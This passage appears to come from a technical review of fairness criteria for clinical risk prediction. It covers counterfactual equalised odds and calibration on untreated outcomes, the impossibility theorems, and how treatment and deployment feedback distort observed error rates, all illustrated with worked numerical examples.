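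Adding the treatment to the model's inputs does not solve the problem. In PREDICT, a model developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication has a predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%, but stopping the drug would not protect her. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that the prediction is higher with medication probably because doctors had prescribed it to people who were already at higher risk for reasons missing from the model.

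A model developed only on untreated patients would still give her about 8%, because those patients differ from the treated ones in the same ways. Coston and colleagues train their model on untreated cases, on the stated assumption that the record contains everything that influences both the treatment decision and the untreated outcome. No data can confirm this assumption. Most developers do not attempt such a correction. According to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), much of the AI now used to forecast the course of a disease still predicts what will happen under usual care.

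### The definitions

The *counterfactual false positive rate* of group a is the share of its patients who would stay well without treatment but whom the model flags. The *counterfactual false negative rate* is the share of those who would deteriorate without treatment but whom the model misses:

cFPR(a) = P(S = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

cFNR(a) = P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a).

*Counterfactual equalised odds* holds when both rates are the same in every group. Since exact equality can make a model too inaccurate to be useful, Mishler and colleagues also define an approximate version, which lets the hospital choose the largest gap it will accept for each rate:

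|cFPR(0) − cFPR(1)| ≤ ε⁺ and |cFNR(0) − cFNR(1)| ≤ ε⁻.

*Counterfactual predictive parity* compares patients with the same flag:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for s = 0 and s = 1.

*Counterfactual calibration* within groups requires that, among patients of each group with a score of r, a fraction r would have the outcome without treatment:

P(Y⁰ = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses a weaker version, in which the average score in each subgroup must equal the subgroup's average untreated risk. A model can meet this criterion while overestimating risk for some members of a subgroup and underestimating it for others.

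An example shows how far these criteria can differ from their observed counterparts. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, and in both groups 300 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags these 300 patients in each group with a score of 100% and scores everyone else 0%. Doctors treat 200 of the 300 in group 1 but only 60 of the 300 in group 0, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of those treated.

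| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate untreated (all flagged) | 300 | 300 |
| Received treatment | 200 | 60 |
| Saved by treatment | 100 | 30 |
| Deteriorated | 200 | 270 |
| Did not deteriorate | 800 | 730 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Observed false positive rate | 100/800 = 12.5% | 30/730 = 4.1% |
| Observed event rate among the flagged | 200/300 = 67% | 270/300 = 90% |

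The model predicts every untreated outcome correctly, so it satisfies all three counterfactual criteria. The patients who appear in the records as false positives are all people whom the treatment saved. Someone who counted them as errors would conclude that the model raises three times as many false alarms in group 1, violates predictive parity and overestimates risk, especially in group 1.

### When equal observed rates carry over

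Suppose the hospital tries to correct the apparent unfairness by flagging 61 more patients in group 0, all of whom would stay well without treatment. The observed false positive rate there rises to 91/730, or 12.5%, the same as in group 1. The observed false negative rate is still zero in both groups, so the model now satisfies ordinary equalised odds. But the correction has made the model unfair by the counterfactual criterion, because the counterfactual false positive rate has risen from zero to 61/700, or 8.7%, in group 0 and is still zero in group 1.

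Coston and colleagues prove three theorems about when parity in observed outcomes guarantees parity in untreated outcomes. Each assumes that every category being compared includes some untreated patients.

- *Base rates.* If the groups have equal observed base rates, they have equal untreated base rates if and only if a balance condition holds.
- *Predictive parity.* If observed predictive parity holds, counterfactual predictive parity holds if and only if the same kind of balance exists among flagged patients and, separately, among unflagged ones.
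- *Equalised odds.* If observed equalised odds holds, counterfactual equalised odds holds if and only if a longer balance condition does, which also involves the flags and the groups' base rates.

For base rates, the condition is that for each outcome y and each group a,

P(D = 1, Y¹ = y) − P(D = 1, Y¹ = y | A = a) = P(Y⁰ = y) × [P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = y) − P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = a)].

The left-hand side measures how far the group differs from the whole population in treated patients' outcomes. The right-hand side measures how far the group differs in how often doctors treat patients with a given untreated outcome. If the treatment never harms anyone, the condition is equivalent to the treatment saving the same share of each group. In the example, it saved 10% of group 1 and 3% of group 0, which turned equal untreated base rates of 30% into observed rates of 20% and 27%.

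Coston and colleagues also give independence conditions that are sufficient for balance. For base rates, there are two. Doctors must treat patients with the same untreated outcome equally often in each group, and the combination of treatment received and outcome under treatment must have the same distribution in each group. For predictive parity, both must hold among flagged patients and among unflagged patients. Equalised odds needs the most:

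- The groups have the same base rates, both observed and untreated.
- Among patients with the same flag and the same untreated outcome, doctors treat each group equally often.
- The combination of flag, treatment and outcome under treatment has the same distribution in each group.

The last of these requires, among other things, that the model flag the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

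These independence conditions fail if doctors favour one group among equally needy patients, but they can also fail when doctors are impartial. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that assigns a tutor to pupils regardless of sex, but the tutor is effective only with boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring then has a higher observed false positive rate for boys. When the conditions fail, the two sides of the balance condition could still be equal by coincidence, but there is no reason to expect it.

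### What happens when developers equalise the wrong rates

Coston and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulated cases in two groups of about equal size. The groups had the same untreated risks, and treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%. The groups differed only in their treatment rates, which were 71% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. The researchers trained a model to predict the untreated outcome and then applied a standard *post-processing* method, which adjusts a finished model's scores to equalise the groups' observed error rates.

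The method uses generalised error rates, which are averages based on the score R and need no threshold. The counterfactual generalised false negative rate is the average of 1 − R among people who would have the outcome without treatment. The counterfactual generalised false positive rate is the average of R among people who would not.

| | Group 1 (treated more) | Group 0 (treated less) |
|---|---|---|
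| Observed false negative rate, before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed false negative rate, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, after | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The original model treated the groups equally by the counterfactual measure. The adjustment removed an observed gap of 0.02 but created a counterfactual gap of 0.06. It made the scores less sensitive to need in both groups, especially in group 0, whose members were already less likely to get a beneficial treatment. In a related experiment, reweighting the training data to equalise the observed base rates made the untreated base rates unequal. The simulation shows that such harm can occur, but its size depends on the chosen treatment rates and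 on the treatment being unusually effective.

A tutoring example from Mishler and colleagues starts from a different model and harms the group that had received more help. Without a tutor, 40% of a minority group and 20% of the majority would fail. Before the school adopts a model, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40% in the majority. The school then adopts a model with equal observed error rates: it flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass. Let q be the share of students needing a tutor who had one, and let m be the probability that tutoring rescues such a student. Mishler and colleagues assume that the flag depends only on the observed outcome and the group, so the share of needy students whom the model flags is

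0.8 × (1 − qm) + 0.1 × qm = 0.8 − 0.7qm.

If tutoring always works, the model flags 38% of the minority students who need help and 52% of the majority students who do. The more often earlier tutoring worked, the more the model misclassifies students who succeeded because of it as never having needed a tutor. If the school assigns tutors strictly by the flag and tutoring works for more than about half of those who need it, fewer of the minority students who need a tutor get one than before the model was introduced.

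Which group is worse off therefore depends on what the model predicts. A model that predicts observed outcomes tends to miss patients in the group that past treatment helped more. Predicting untreated outcomes avoids this, but forcing the model's observed error rates to match across groups can make its predictions worse for the group that treatment helped less.

### Error rates or predictive parity?

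Replacing Y with Y⁰ does not remove the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity, so a hospital still has to choose between them. Mishler and colleagues prefer equal error rates because of their effect on decisions. They want doctors to treat patients with the same untreated outcome equally often in each group, or D ⊥ A | Y⁰, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Counterfactual equalised odds guarantees this if a doctor decides on the basis of the flag and other information that, among patients with the same untreated outcome, is unrelated to both the flag and the group.

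Counterfactual predictive parity does not guarantee this. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in group 1 and 200 of 1,000 in group 0 would deteriorate without treatment. A model flags 600 patients in group 1 and 200 in group 0. In both groups, 60% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, so parity holds. If doctors treat every flagged patient, they treat 360 of the 400 patients in group 1 who would otherwise deteriorate (90%), but only 120 of the 200 in group 0 (60%).

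The argument for equal error rates has two weaknesses in practice. First, a doctor's other information may well depend on the patient's group, for example if staff examine some patients less thoroughly. Second, patients who would deteriorate without treatment may not benefit from it. In the first example, half of the treated patients still deteriorated. Coston and colleagues therefore recommend their measures where the aim is to treat those at highest risk, and suggest other measures where the aim is to find those who will respond best.

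### Calibration to observed or untreated outcomes

Whether a score seems calibrated depends on the outcome used to check it. Coston and colleagues show this using more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The "treatment" was an investigation of the family, and the outcome was another call about the child within six months. They trained one model to predict observed outcomes and another to predict what would happen without an investigation.

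The second model seemed to overestimate risk and to be poorly calibrated by race when its predictions were compared with the observed outcomes. Cases involving Black families had been more likely to lead to an investigation, which reduced the risk of another call. The second model was well calibrated for both Black and white families when its predictions were compared with estimates of the untreated outcome, while the first model underestimated risk for both groups on that comparison.

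Those estimates assume that the records capture what influenced the screening decisions, so Coston and colleagues added a check that does not use the estimates, based on cases in which the authorities eventually removed the child from home. If each model were used to select half of all calls for investigation, the same share that staff were selecting, the model of untreated risk would include 73% of these serious cases and the model of observed outcomes only a little over half. This supports the estimates, although removal also reflects social workers' judgement and is a different outcome from a repeat call.

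Medical researchers call this type of forecast *prediction under intervention*. The model estimates risk under a treatment that its developers specify in advance. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, developed several such models of cardiovascular risk using the records of 4 million people in Britain. Their example patient is Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model estimates her ten-year risk at 17.68% with blood pressure drugs and 15.32% without, as though the drugs were harmful. When the researchers fixed the drugs' effect at a value from earlier research, the estimates became 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without.

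When Jane returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the model predicts a risk without the drugs of 14.96%. This is too low because the model counts the drugs' benefit twice, once through the treatment entry and again through her lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment, which gives an untreated risk of 17.54% at both visits. A model that predicts Y⁰ for someone already on treatment may therefore need an untreated version of the record as well.

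Such predictions are harder to check than to make. Sperrin and colleagues found good calibration for most of their models, but they had constructed the test outcomes using the same assumed drug effects as the models. They also tried a method that keeps only patients who stayed on a given treatment strategy and gives them extra weight to represent everyone else, and their final model then appeared miscalibrated. But a small fraction of the patients received most of the weight, and the same method reversed the direction of the treatment effects, which suggests that important differences between patients were missing from the data. Sperrin and colleagues therefore could not establish whether the model was calibrated, even with millions of records.

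### How deployment changes calibration

Once doctors start acting on a score, the outcomes change again, and the models that prompt the most successful treatment may look the least accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

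In the example with two groups of 1,000, suppose that doctors now treat all 300 flagged patients in each group, and the treatment still saves half. In both groups, the observed event rate among the flagged falls to 50% and the observed false positive rate becomes 150/850, or 17.6%. The gap between the groups has closed because doctors now treat them alike, but a score of 100% appears to overstate the risk twofold. Counterfactual calibration has not changed, since all 300 in each group would still deteriorate if left untreated. If developers then retrain the model on these records without allowing for treatment, it will give lower scores to the patients whom the treatment is saving.

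*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this point for a simple setting, in which patients differ in a single yes/no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a model is calibrated to observed outcomes both before and after deployment, then for each type of patient either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect. In that setting, a hospital that requires stable calibration to observed outcomes will therefore accept only models that do not change patients' health.

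The opposite feedback loop occurs when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant recipient with lung failure, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Checking the model against outcomes without ECMO would not expose the harm, because these patients do die without it. The hospital would need to know how they would fare with ECMO. Counterfactual equalised odds based on Y⁰ therefore suits decisions in which a high untreated risk is a reason to treat, but it can mislead when doctors withhold treatment because that risk is high.

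One way to keep learning about untreated risk is to give some patients standard care regardless of their scores and retrain the model on their outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as effective but ethically troubling when the stakes are high. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not, though they acknowledge that such trials are slow and expensive. They also note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting on prediction models, does not require developers to say how treatment prompted by a model may affect the model's later performance.

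### Choosing a baseline when everyone gets some care

Mishler and colleagues regard "no intervention" (for example, not investigating a family) as the natural baseline in most of the settings they consider. A hospital patient always receives some care, so Y⁰ is undefined until someone specifies which treatment is absent and what care the patient receives instead.

In some studies the baseline is an active treatment. Neher and Wolfson examined six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs. They defined Y⁰ as the outcome with the older drug, streptokinase, rather than with no drug. Because the trial assigned the drugs at random, this comparison avoids confounding by doctors' choice of drug. The models were generally well calibrated overall but not in every subgroup. One underestimated risk among 5,013 patients outside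 the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease.

Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, defined "untreated" more narrowly, as having no surgery but still receiving radiotherapy and hormone treatment where these were given. They studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis, and simulated what would have happened if none had. A model developed without regard to treatment underestimated the risk of spread among the men who had no surgery in the original data, but was close to calibrated in the simulated population. The simulated men also died more often from other causes, so fewer lived long enough for the cancer to spread. In the original data, men who had surgery had a 61% lower rate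 of death from other causes. Much of that gap seems more likely to reflect surgeons' preference for healthier patients than a benefit of the operation, so the simulation may overestimate deaths from other causes.

Van Geloven and colleagues object that "current care", a seemingly more realistic baseline, is often poorly defined, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for a particular patient. If current care is better for one group, using it as the baseline also builds that disparity into the fairness standard. In the two-group example, it would bring back the observed base rates of 20% and 27% and hide that both groups have the same need.

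A baseline must also be one that patients could realistically experience. When doctors almost always treat a certain type of patient, the records contain little evidence of what would happen without treatment. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving such cases out, since staff don't need a score to decide about them. But if these patients are more common in one group, leaving them out changes which patients the fairness criterion compares. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) instead proposes predicting outcomes if the probability of treatment were higher or lower than it is now, rather than zero for everyone. This requires less of the data, but the result is no longer the untreated risk.

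The choice of baseline can decide whether a model satisfies counterfactual equalised odds. Suppose the 300 patients in each group are those who would deteriorate without antibiotics but with the usual intravenous fluids. If the baseline also excluded fluids, 50 more patients in group 0 might deteriorate and none in group 1. The same flags would then miss 50 of 350 patients in group 0, or 14%, and the model would no longer meet the criterion.

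## Why equal error rates and calibration cannot usually both hold

In the previous section's example, the model that flagged 300 patients in each group met every counterfactual criterion at once. It predicted every untreated outcome correctly, and both groups had the same untreated base rate. Both conditions are unusual. When neither holds, equal error rates conflict with calibration and predictive parity, and no algorithm can remove the conflict. Researchers first proved this for observed outcomes, and the proof for yes/no flags needs only arithmetic.

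### The arithmetic of a flag

Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. The patients who deteriorate and have a flag make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, so false alarms make up a share p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of patients who stay well, gives the false positive rate:

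FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova uses this identity to show that if two groups have different base rates, a model with the same PPV in both must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. We can compare two models in a case where 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 deteriorate.

| Model | Group | Base rate | FNR | PPV | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV | 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
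| Equal PPV | 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5.2% |
| Equal error rates | 1 | 30% | 30% | 75% | 10% |
| Equal error rates | 0 | 10% | 30% | 44% | 10% |

With the first model, a flagged patient in either group has a 60% risk of deteriorating. But among patients who will stay well, those in group 1 are almost four times as likely to be flagged and to receive any unnecessary treatment that follows.

The second model raises false alarms equally often among the well patients of each group, but a flag indicates a higher risk in group 1 than in group 0. Among 1,000 patients in group 1, it raises 210 correct flags and 70 false alarms. Among 1,000 in group 0, it raises 70 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so a flagged patient in that group will probably stay well. A doctor who knows this has a reason to take the flag less seriously in group 0.

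The same problem affects any diagnostic test. Rearranging the identity gives Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR.

A flag from the second model multiplies the odds of deterioration by 0.7/0.1 = 7 in both groups. The odds rise from 3:7 to 3:1 in group 1, but only from 1:9 to 7:9 in group 0. Flagged patients in group 1 are therefore at higher risk than those in group 0, even though the model's error rates are equal, because the groups started with different risks.

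Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. Of the defendants in the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

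The identity allows one exception. If a model flags only patients who are certain to deteriorate, its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of cases in each. But predictive parity then holds only for flagged patients. If the model missed 30% of cases in each group, 11% of unflagged patients would deteriorate in group 1 and 3% in group 0. If predictive parity must hold for unflagged patients too, only a flag that is always right or always wrong can also satisfy equalised odds.

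### The proof for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration within groups. They also require that patients who stay well have the same average score, x, in each group, and that patients who deteriorate have the same average score, y, in each group. In the terms of the previous section, x is the generalised false positive rate and 1 − y is the generalised false negative rate.

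The proof relies on a simple consequence of calibration: a group's scores add up to the number of its patients who deteriorate. On the ward of 1,000 patients from the first section, 720 scores of 5% add up to 36, and the other three rows add 4, 24 and 36. The total is 100, which is how many patients deteriorated. For a group of N patients, of whom μ deteriorate,

(N − μ) × x + μ × y = μ.

With 1,000 patients in each group and base rates of 30% and 10%, this gives two equations:

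700x + 300y = 300

900x + 100y = 100.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every patient who stays well must score 0% and every patient who deteriorates must score 100%.

The ward shows what goes wrong when a model falls short of this. Its base rate is 10%, and the average score is 9.1% among patients who stayed well and 17.8% among those who deteriorated. If a model produced the same two averages in a group with a base rate of 30%, its scores would be far too low, adding up to only 117 for every 1,000 patients when 300 of them deteriorate.

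Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that all three conditions can hold only if the record determines every patient's outcome, which makes perfect prediction possible, or if the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to any way of assigning risks, including human judgement. Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Unless the test is perfect, either its estimates must be skewed for at least one sex, or its average estimate must differ between men and women among carriers or among non-carriers.

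### How much the groups must differ

Allowing small violations does not help much when the outcome is common. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if all three conditions hold approximately, the base rates must be approximately equal or the predictions approximately perfect. Their formula implies that with a tolerance of 1%, either the base rates differ by at most 10.5 percentage points, or the average score among patients who deteriorate is at least 89.5% in both groups.

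For rare outcomes this bound is uninformative, because two base rates below 10% cannot be that far apart. The exact equation is more useful. In the Stanford hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues used, 0.7% of patients under 45 died in hospital, compared with 3.6% of those aged 65 or over. Suppose a calibrated model gave the patients who died an average score of 30% in both age groups. The average score among survivors would then have to be 0.5% in the younger group and 2.6% in the older group, a difference of only about two percentage points but a fivefold difference in relative terms.

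In the same records, mortality ranged only from 1.9% to 2.5% across the recorded racial and ethnic groups, so differing base rates would make equal error rates and calibration conflict much less across these groups than across age groups. However, 7.2% of patients whose race was unknown died.

### Why equal base rates are not enough

When base rates are equal, a model can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but a useful model may not satisfy them. Suppose that 30% of each group deteriorates, but the hospital has detailed records only for group 1. The model gives half of group 1 a score of 50% and the other half 10%. It cannot distinguish between patients in group 0, so it gives them all 30%.

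The scores are calibrated in both groups, but they are more accurate in group 1 for both kinds of patient. Among patients who deteriorate, the average score is 43% in group 1 and 30% in group 0. Among patients who stay well, it is 24% in group 1 and 30% in group 0. With these records, the only way to keep the scores calibrated and make both averages equal across the groups is to give everyone 30%, which discards the information about group 1 without improving the predictions for group 0.

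Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that the most accurate calibrated model gives each record its own true risk. Unless that model also satisfies the other two conditions, any model that satisfies them is less accurate. If patients with the same record must get the same score, deciding whether any non-constant score can meet all three conditions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case efficiently.

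### Equal error rates at a single threshold

Chouldechova's result concerns only flags, and Kleinberg and colleagues' result concerns only scores. Neither prevents a calibrated score from producing flags with equal error rates at one particular threshold. For example, suppose the second model in the table gives flagged patients a score of 75% in group 1 and 44% in group 0, and unflagged patients 12.5% and 3.6% respectively. These scores equal the actual risks, so they are calibrated, and a threshold of 15% produces the equal error rates in the table.

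Such a model still fails predictive parity, and its error rates are equal only at some thresholds. At a 50% threshold, it would flag nobody in group 0. If the base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot have equal error rates at every threshold. A group's average score equals its flag rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so this would mean equal values of x and y, which the proof rules out.

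### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

Developers often start with a model that is already close to calibrated. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that low prediction error often implies calibration within groups, without extra computation. A natural compromise is to keep calibration and equalise only the more important error rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is possible and what its drawbacks are.

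For any calibrated model, the equation in the proof becomes

generalised FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalised FPR.

A calibrated model's two generalised error rates for a group therefore rise and fall together. Both can fall to zero, and they are highest when the model gives everyone in the group the base rate p, which makes the generalised FPR p and the generalised FNR 1 − p.

Suppose that a calibrated model has a generalised FNR of 50% in group 1, where the base rate is 30%, and 60% in group 0, where it is 10%. The hospital wants to equalise this rate but cannot improve the predictions for group 0, so it has to make those for group 1 worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen share of the group, α, with the group's base rate:

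α = (60% − 50%)/(70% − 50%) = 1/2.

The 70% is the generalised FNR that group 1 would have if everyone in it got the base rate as their score. Half of group 1 now gets a score of 30% regardless of their records.

| | Group 1, before | Group 1, after | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised FNR | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Generalised FPR | 21.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |

The scores are still calibrated, because 30% of a random sample of group 1 will deteriorate. But the gap in generalised false positive rates has grown from about 15 to 19 percentage points. At the ward's 15% threshold, a patient in group 1 with a true risk of 5% may now get a flag by chance. A patient with a true risk of 80% may get the same score of 30% and seem much less urgent.

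To equalise the generalised FPR instead, the hospital would have to raise the rate in group 0 from 6.7% to 21.4%, but no calibrated model for that group can have a rate above 10%.

A different algorithm might spread the errors more evenly within group 1, but it could not reduce their total. In any calibrated model, the base rate and the required error rate together determine the other error rate. Pleiss and colleagues also allow the hospital to equalise a weighted sum of the two error rates instead of a single rate. They prove that equalising two different sums of this kind again requires perfect prediction.

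Pleiss and colleagues tested the compromise on three datasets. In one, of 906 adults, some with heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older people, weighting a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. The model needed little adjustment, but only because its weighted error rate was already nearly the same in both age groups, and the adjustment did not equalise either the false positive or the false negative rate separately. In an income prediction task, equalising the false negative rates of men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. In the COMPAS data, it was impossible to equalise the false positive rates while keeping calibration. They suggest that developers may do better to choose one goal, and that the most valuable change would be to improve the model for the group it serves worse, through more data or more informative variables.

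### The same conflict for untreated outcomes

The proofs use nothing about the outcome except that each patient either has it or does not. They therefore work just as well with Y⁰ in place of Y, and Mishler and colleagues note that the criteria conflict in either case. What changes is the base rate. Writing p⁰ for the share of a group that would deteriorate without treatment, and cPPV for the share of flagged patients who would do so, Chouldechova's identity becomes

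cFPR = p⁰/(1 − p⁰) × (1 − cPPV)/cPPV × (1 − cFNR).

Treatment affects the observed base rates but not the untreated ones, so unequal treatment can create a conflict for the observed outcomes when there is none for Y⁰. In the simulation by Coston and colleagues described in the previous section, the original model was calibrated to the untreated outcome and had equal counterfactual error rates. This was possible, even though the model was far from perfect, because the untreated base rates were equal. But group 1 received more treatment, so its observed base rate was lower, and no imperfect model could have been calibrated to the observed outcomes with equal error rates. As the researchers increased the bias in treatment, the observed base rates moved further apart while the untreated ones stayed the same.

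Treatment can also hide a conflict by bringing the observed base rates closer together than the untreated ones. In the tutoring example from Mishler and colleagues, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without tutoring. If tutoring always works, only 16% and 12% fail. If the school gave tutors to 70% of the minority students who needed them, instead of 60%, 12% of each group would fail. The observed base rates would then be equal, but the base rates for a model of untreated risk would still be 40% and 20%.

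A hospital therefore cannot tell from its observed base rates whether counterfactual equalised odds conflicts with counterfactual calibration. It has to estimate the untreated base rates, and the result may depend on which treatments the baseline excludes. In the earlier antibiotics example, the groups' untreated base rates were equal until the baseline also excluded intravenous fluids. The resulting difference would create a conflict for any imperfect model.

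### Does individual equalised counterfactual odds inherit the conflict?

Pfohl and colleagues define their criterion using a hypothetical change of group, so the argument about Y⁰ does not apply to it. They suggest that calibration or equal predictive values may suit hospitals where staff have limited time and alert fatigue, but they do not analyse whether their own criterion conflicts with calibration.

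A simpler version does. Removing the record, X, from their formula leaves

P(S(a) = s | Y(a) = y, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | Y(a′) = y, A = a).

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, had earlier proposed a closely related criterion, which requires equalised odds in a modified causal model where nothing influences a person's group. If the background factors U are independent of A, both reduce to ordinary equalised odds. For the formula above, the argument has three steps:

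1. The left-hand side concerns patients in their actual group, so S(a) = S and Y(a) = Y. It is therefore P(S = s | Y = y, A = a).
2. On the right-hand side, once the group is set to a′, the flag and the outcome depend only on U. If U is independent of A, both groups have the same mix of background factors, so replacing the condition A = a with A = a′ changes nothing.
3. The right-hand side now concerns patients who really belong to group a′, so it is P(S = s | Y = y, A = a′).

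The two sides are equal exactly when the groups have the same error rates. The simpler version therefore conflicts with predictive parity whenever the observed base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

U and A may not be independent. Ritov and colleagues give the example of bad driving, which can cause disability through accidents. A score based on driving records will then have different error rates for disabled and non-disabled drivers, even if disability has no effect on the score. Pfohl and colleagues assume independence in their causal model, but it could fail among hospital patients even if it held in the general population. For example, if longer waits make members of group 1 sicker, they may be admitted with less underlying illness than members of group 0.

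The second step fails for the full criterion, which also conditions on the record. In the emergency department example, a patient who waited six hours has U₁ = 1 in group 1 but U₁ = 4 in group 0. Because patients with the same record have different background factors depending on their group, A = a′ can no longer replace A = a. Averaging over all records does not fix this. The patients who would deteriorate in group a are not always those who would deteriorate in group a′, so the two sides of the formula weight the same records differently.

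The impossibility proofs therefore do not carry over directly. The formula for equalised counterfactual odds often reduces to counterfactual fairness (see the section on changing the group), but the verbal definition requires equal predictions only when the patient's outcome would be the same in both groups. A short calculation shows how much of the conflict remains under the verbal definition.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same mix of background factors. In each, 100 patients would deteriorate whichever group they belonged to, 700 would stay well in either, and 200 would deteriorate only in group 1. The base rates are 30% in group 1 and 10% in group 0, so calibration requires the scores to add up to 300 and 100. The 800 patients whose outcome does not depend on the group must have the same scores in both, so they contribute equally to the two totals. The other 200 must account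 for the whole difference of 200, which is possible only if each scores 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

The model can be imperfect for the other 800 patients. If it gives each of them a score of 12.5%, it is calibrated in both groups and satisfies the individual criterion, despite the unequal base rates. But it is far from satisfying equalised odds, because patients who deteriorate have an average score of 71% in group 1 and 12.5% in group 0.

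The conflict therefore still applies to the individual criterion, but in a weaker form. In this example, the model must identify with certainty every patient whose outcome depends on the group, but it does not have to predict every outcome. If some patients would deteriorate only in group 0, the totals no longer require this certainty. In both cases, developers cannot look up which patients' outcomes depend on the group, because hospital records show each patient's outcome in only one group.

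## When counterfactual fairness agrees with calibration and when it does not

Individual equalised counterfactual odds allows a patient's score to depend on the group if the patient's outcome would depend on it too. Counterfactual fairness does not allow this, so it conflicts more strongly with calibration. If the background factors U are independent of the group A, a counterfactually fair score can be calibrated within groups only when the groups have the same base rate. The main exceptions arise when hospital records cover only selected patients, because selection can make U and A dependent.

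### Why different base rates cause a conflict

The proof has three steps:

1. Counterfactual fairness requires that patients in group a, whatever their records, would have had the same distribution of scores in group a′. Averaging over the records in group a gives P(R = r | A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | A = a).
2. Once we set the group to a′, the score depends only on U. Both groups have the same mix of background factors, so R(a′) has the same distribution in group a as in group a′, where it is simply the actual score. The two groups' scores therefore have the same distribution, which is demographic parity.
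3. The average of a calibrated score in any group is the group's base rate. Demographic parity makes the two averages equal, so the base rates must be equal too.

Perfect prediction removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but not the conflict between calibration and counterfactual fairness. If two groups have base rates of 30% and 10%, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would have average scores of 30% and 10% in those groups, so it could not be counterfactually fair.

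Flags face the same problem. Under demographic parity, the model flags the same share of each group, f. If q is the risk among unflagged patients, the group's base rate is

p = f × PPV + (1 − f) × q.

Predictive parity would make everything on the right-hand side the same in both groups, and the base rates would have to be equal. For equalised odds, the relevant equation is

f = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR.

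Two different base rates can give the same f only if 1 − FNR = FPR. The model would then flag patients who stay well just as often as patients who deteriorate, which would make it useless.

Sometimes the record only narrows U to a range of likely values, and a developer averages the score over that range. Kusner and colleagues note that demographic parity may not hold when the record does not determine U. But the groups' average scores still match, because averaging over all the records in a group recovers the average over U. The third step depends only on these averages, so the conflict with calibration remains.

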